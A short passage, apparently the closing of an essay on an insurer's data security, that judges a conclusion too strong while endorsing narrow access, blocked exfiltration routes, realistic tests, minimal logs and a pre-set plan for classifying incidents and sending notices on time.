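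The conclusion is therefore too strong, though a company that accepted it would get most of the security work right. Narrow access, blocked routes for data to leave, realistic tests and minimal logs serve both purposes. The insurer needs someone else to check whether it may use the data, and someone to check for wrong answers that don't leak data. Because filters and permission settings don't handle incident reporting, it also has to decide in advance who will classify an incident at 4 p.m. on a Monday and make sure the notice goes out by 8 p.m.
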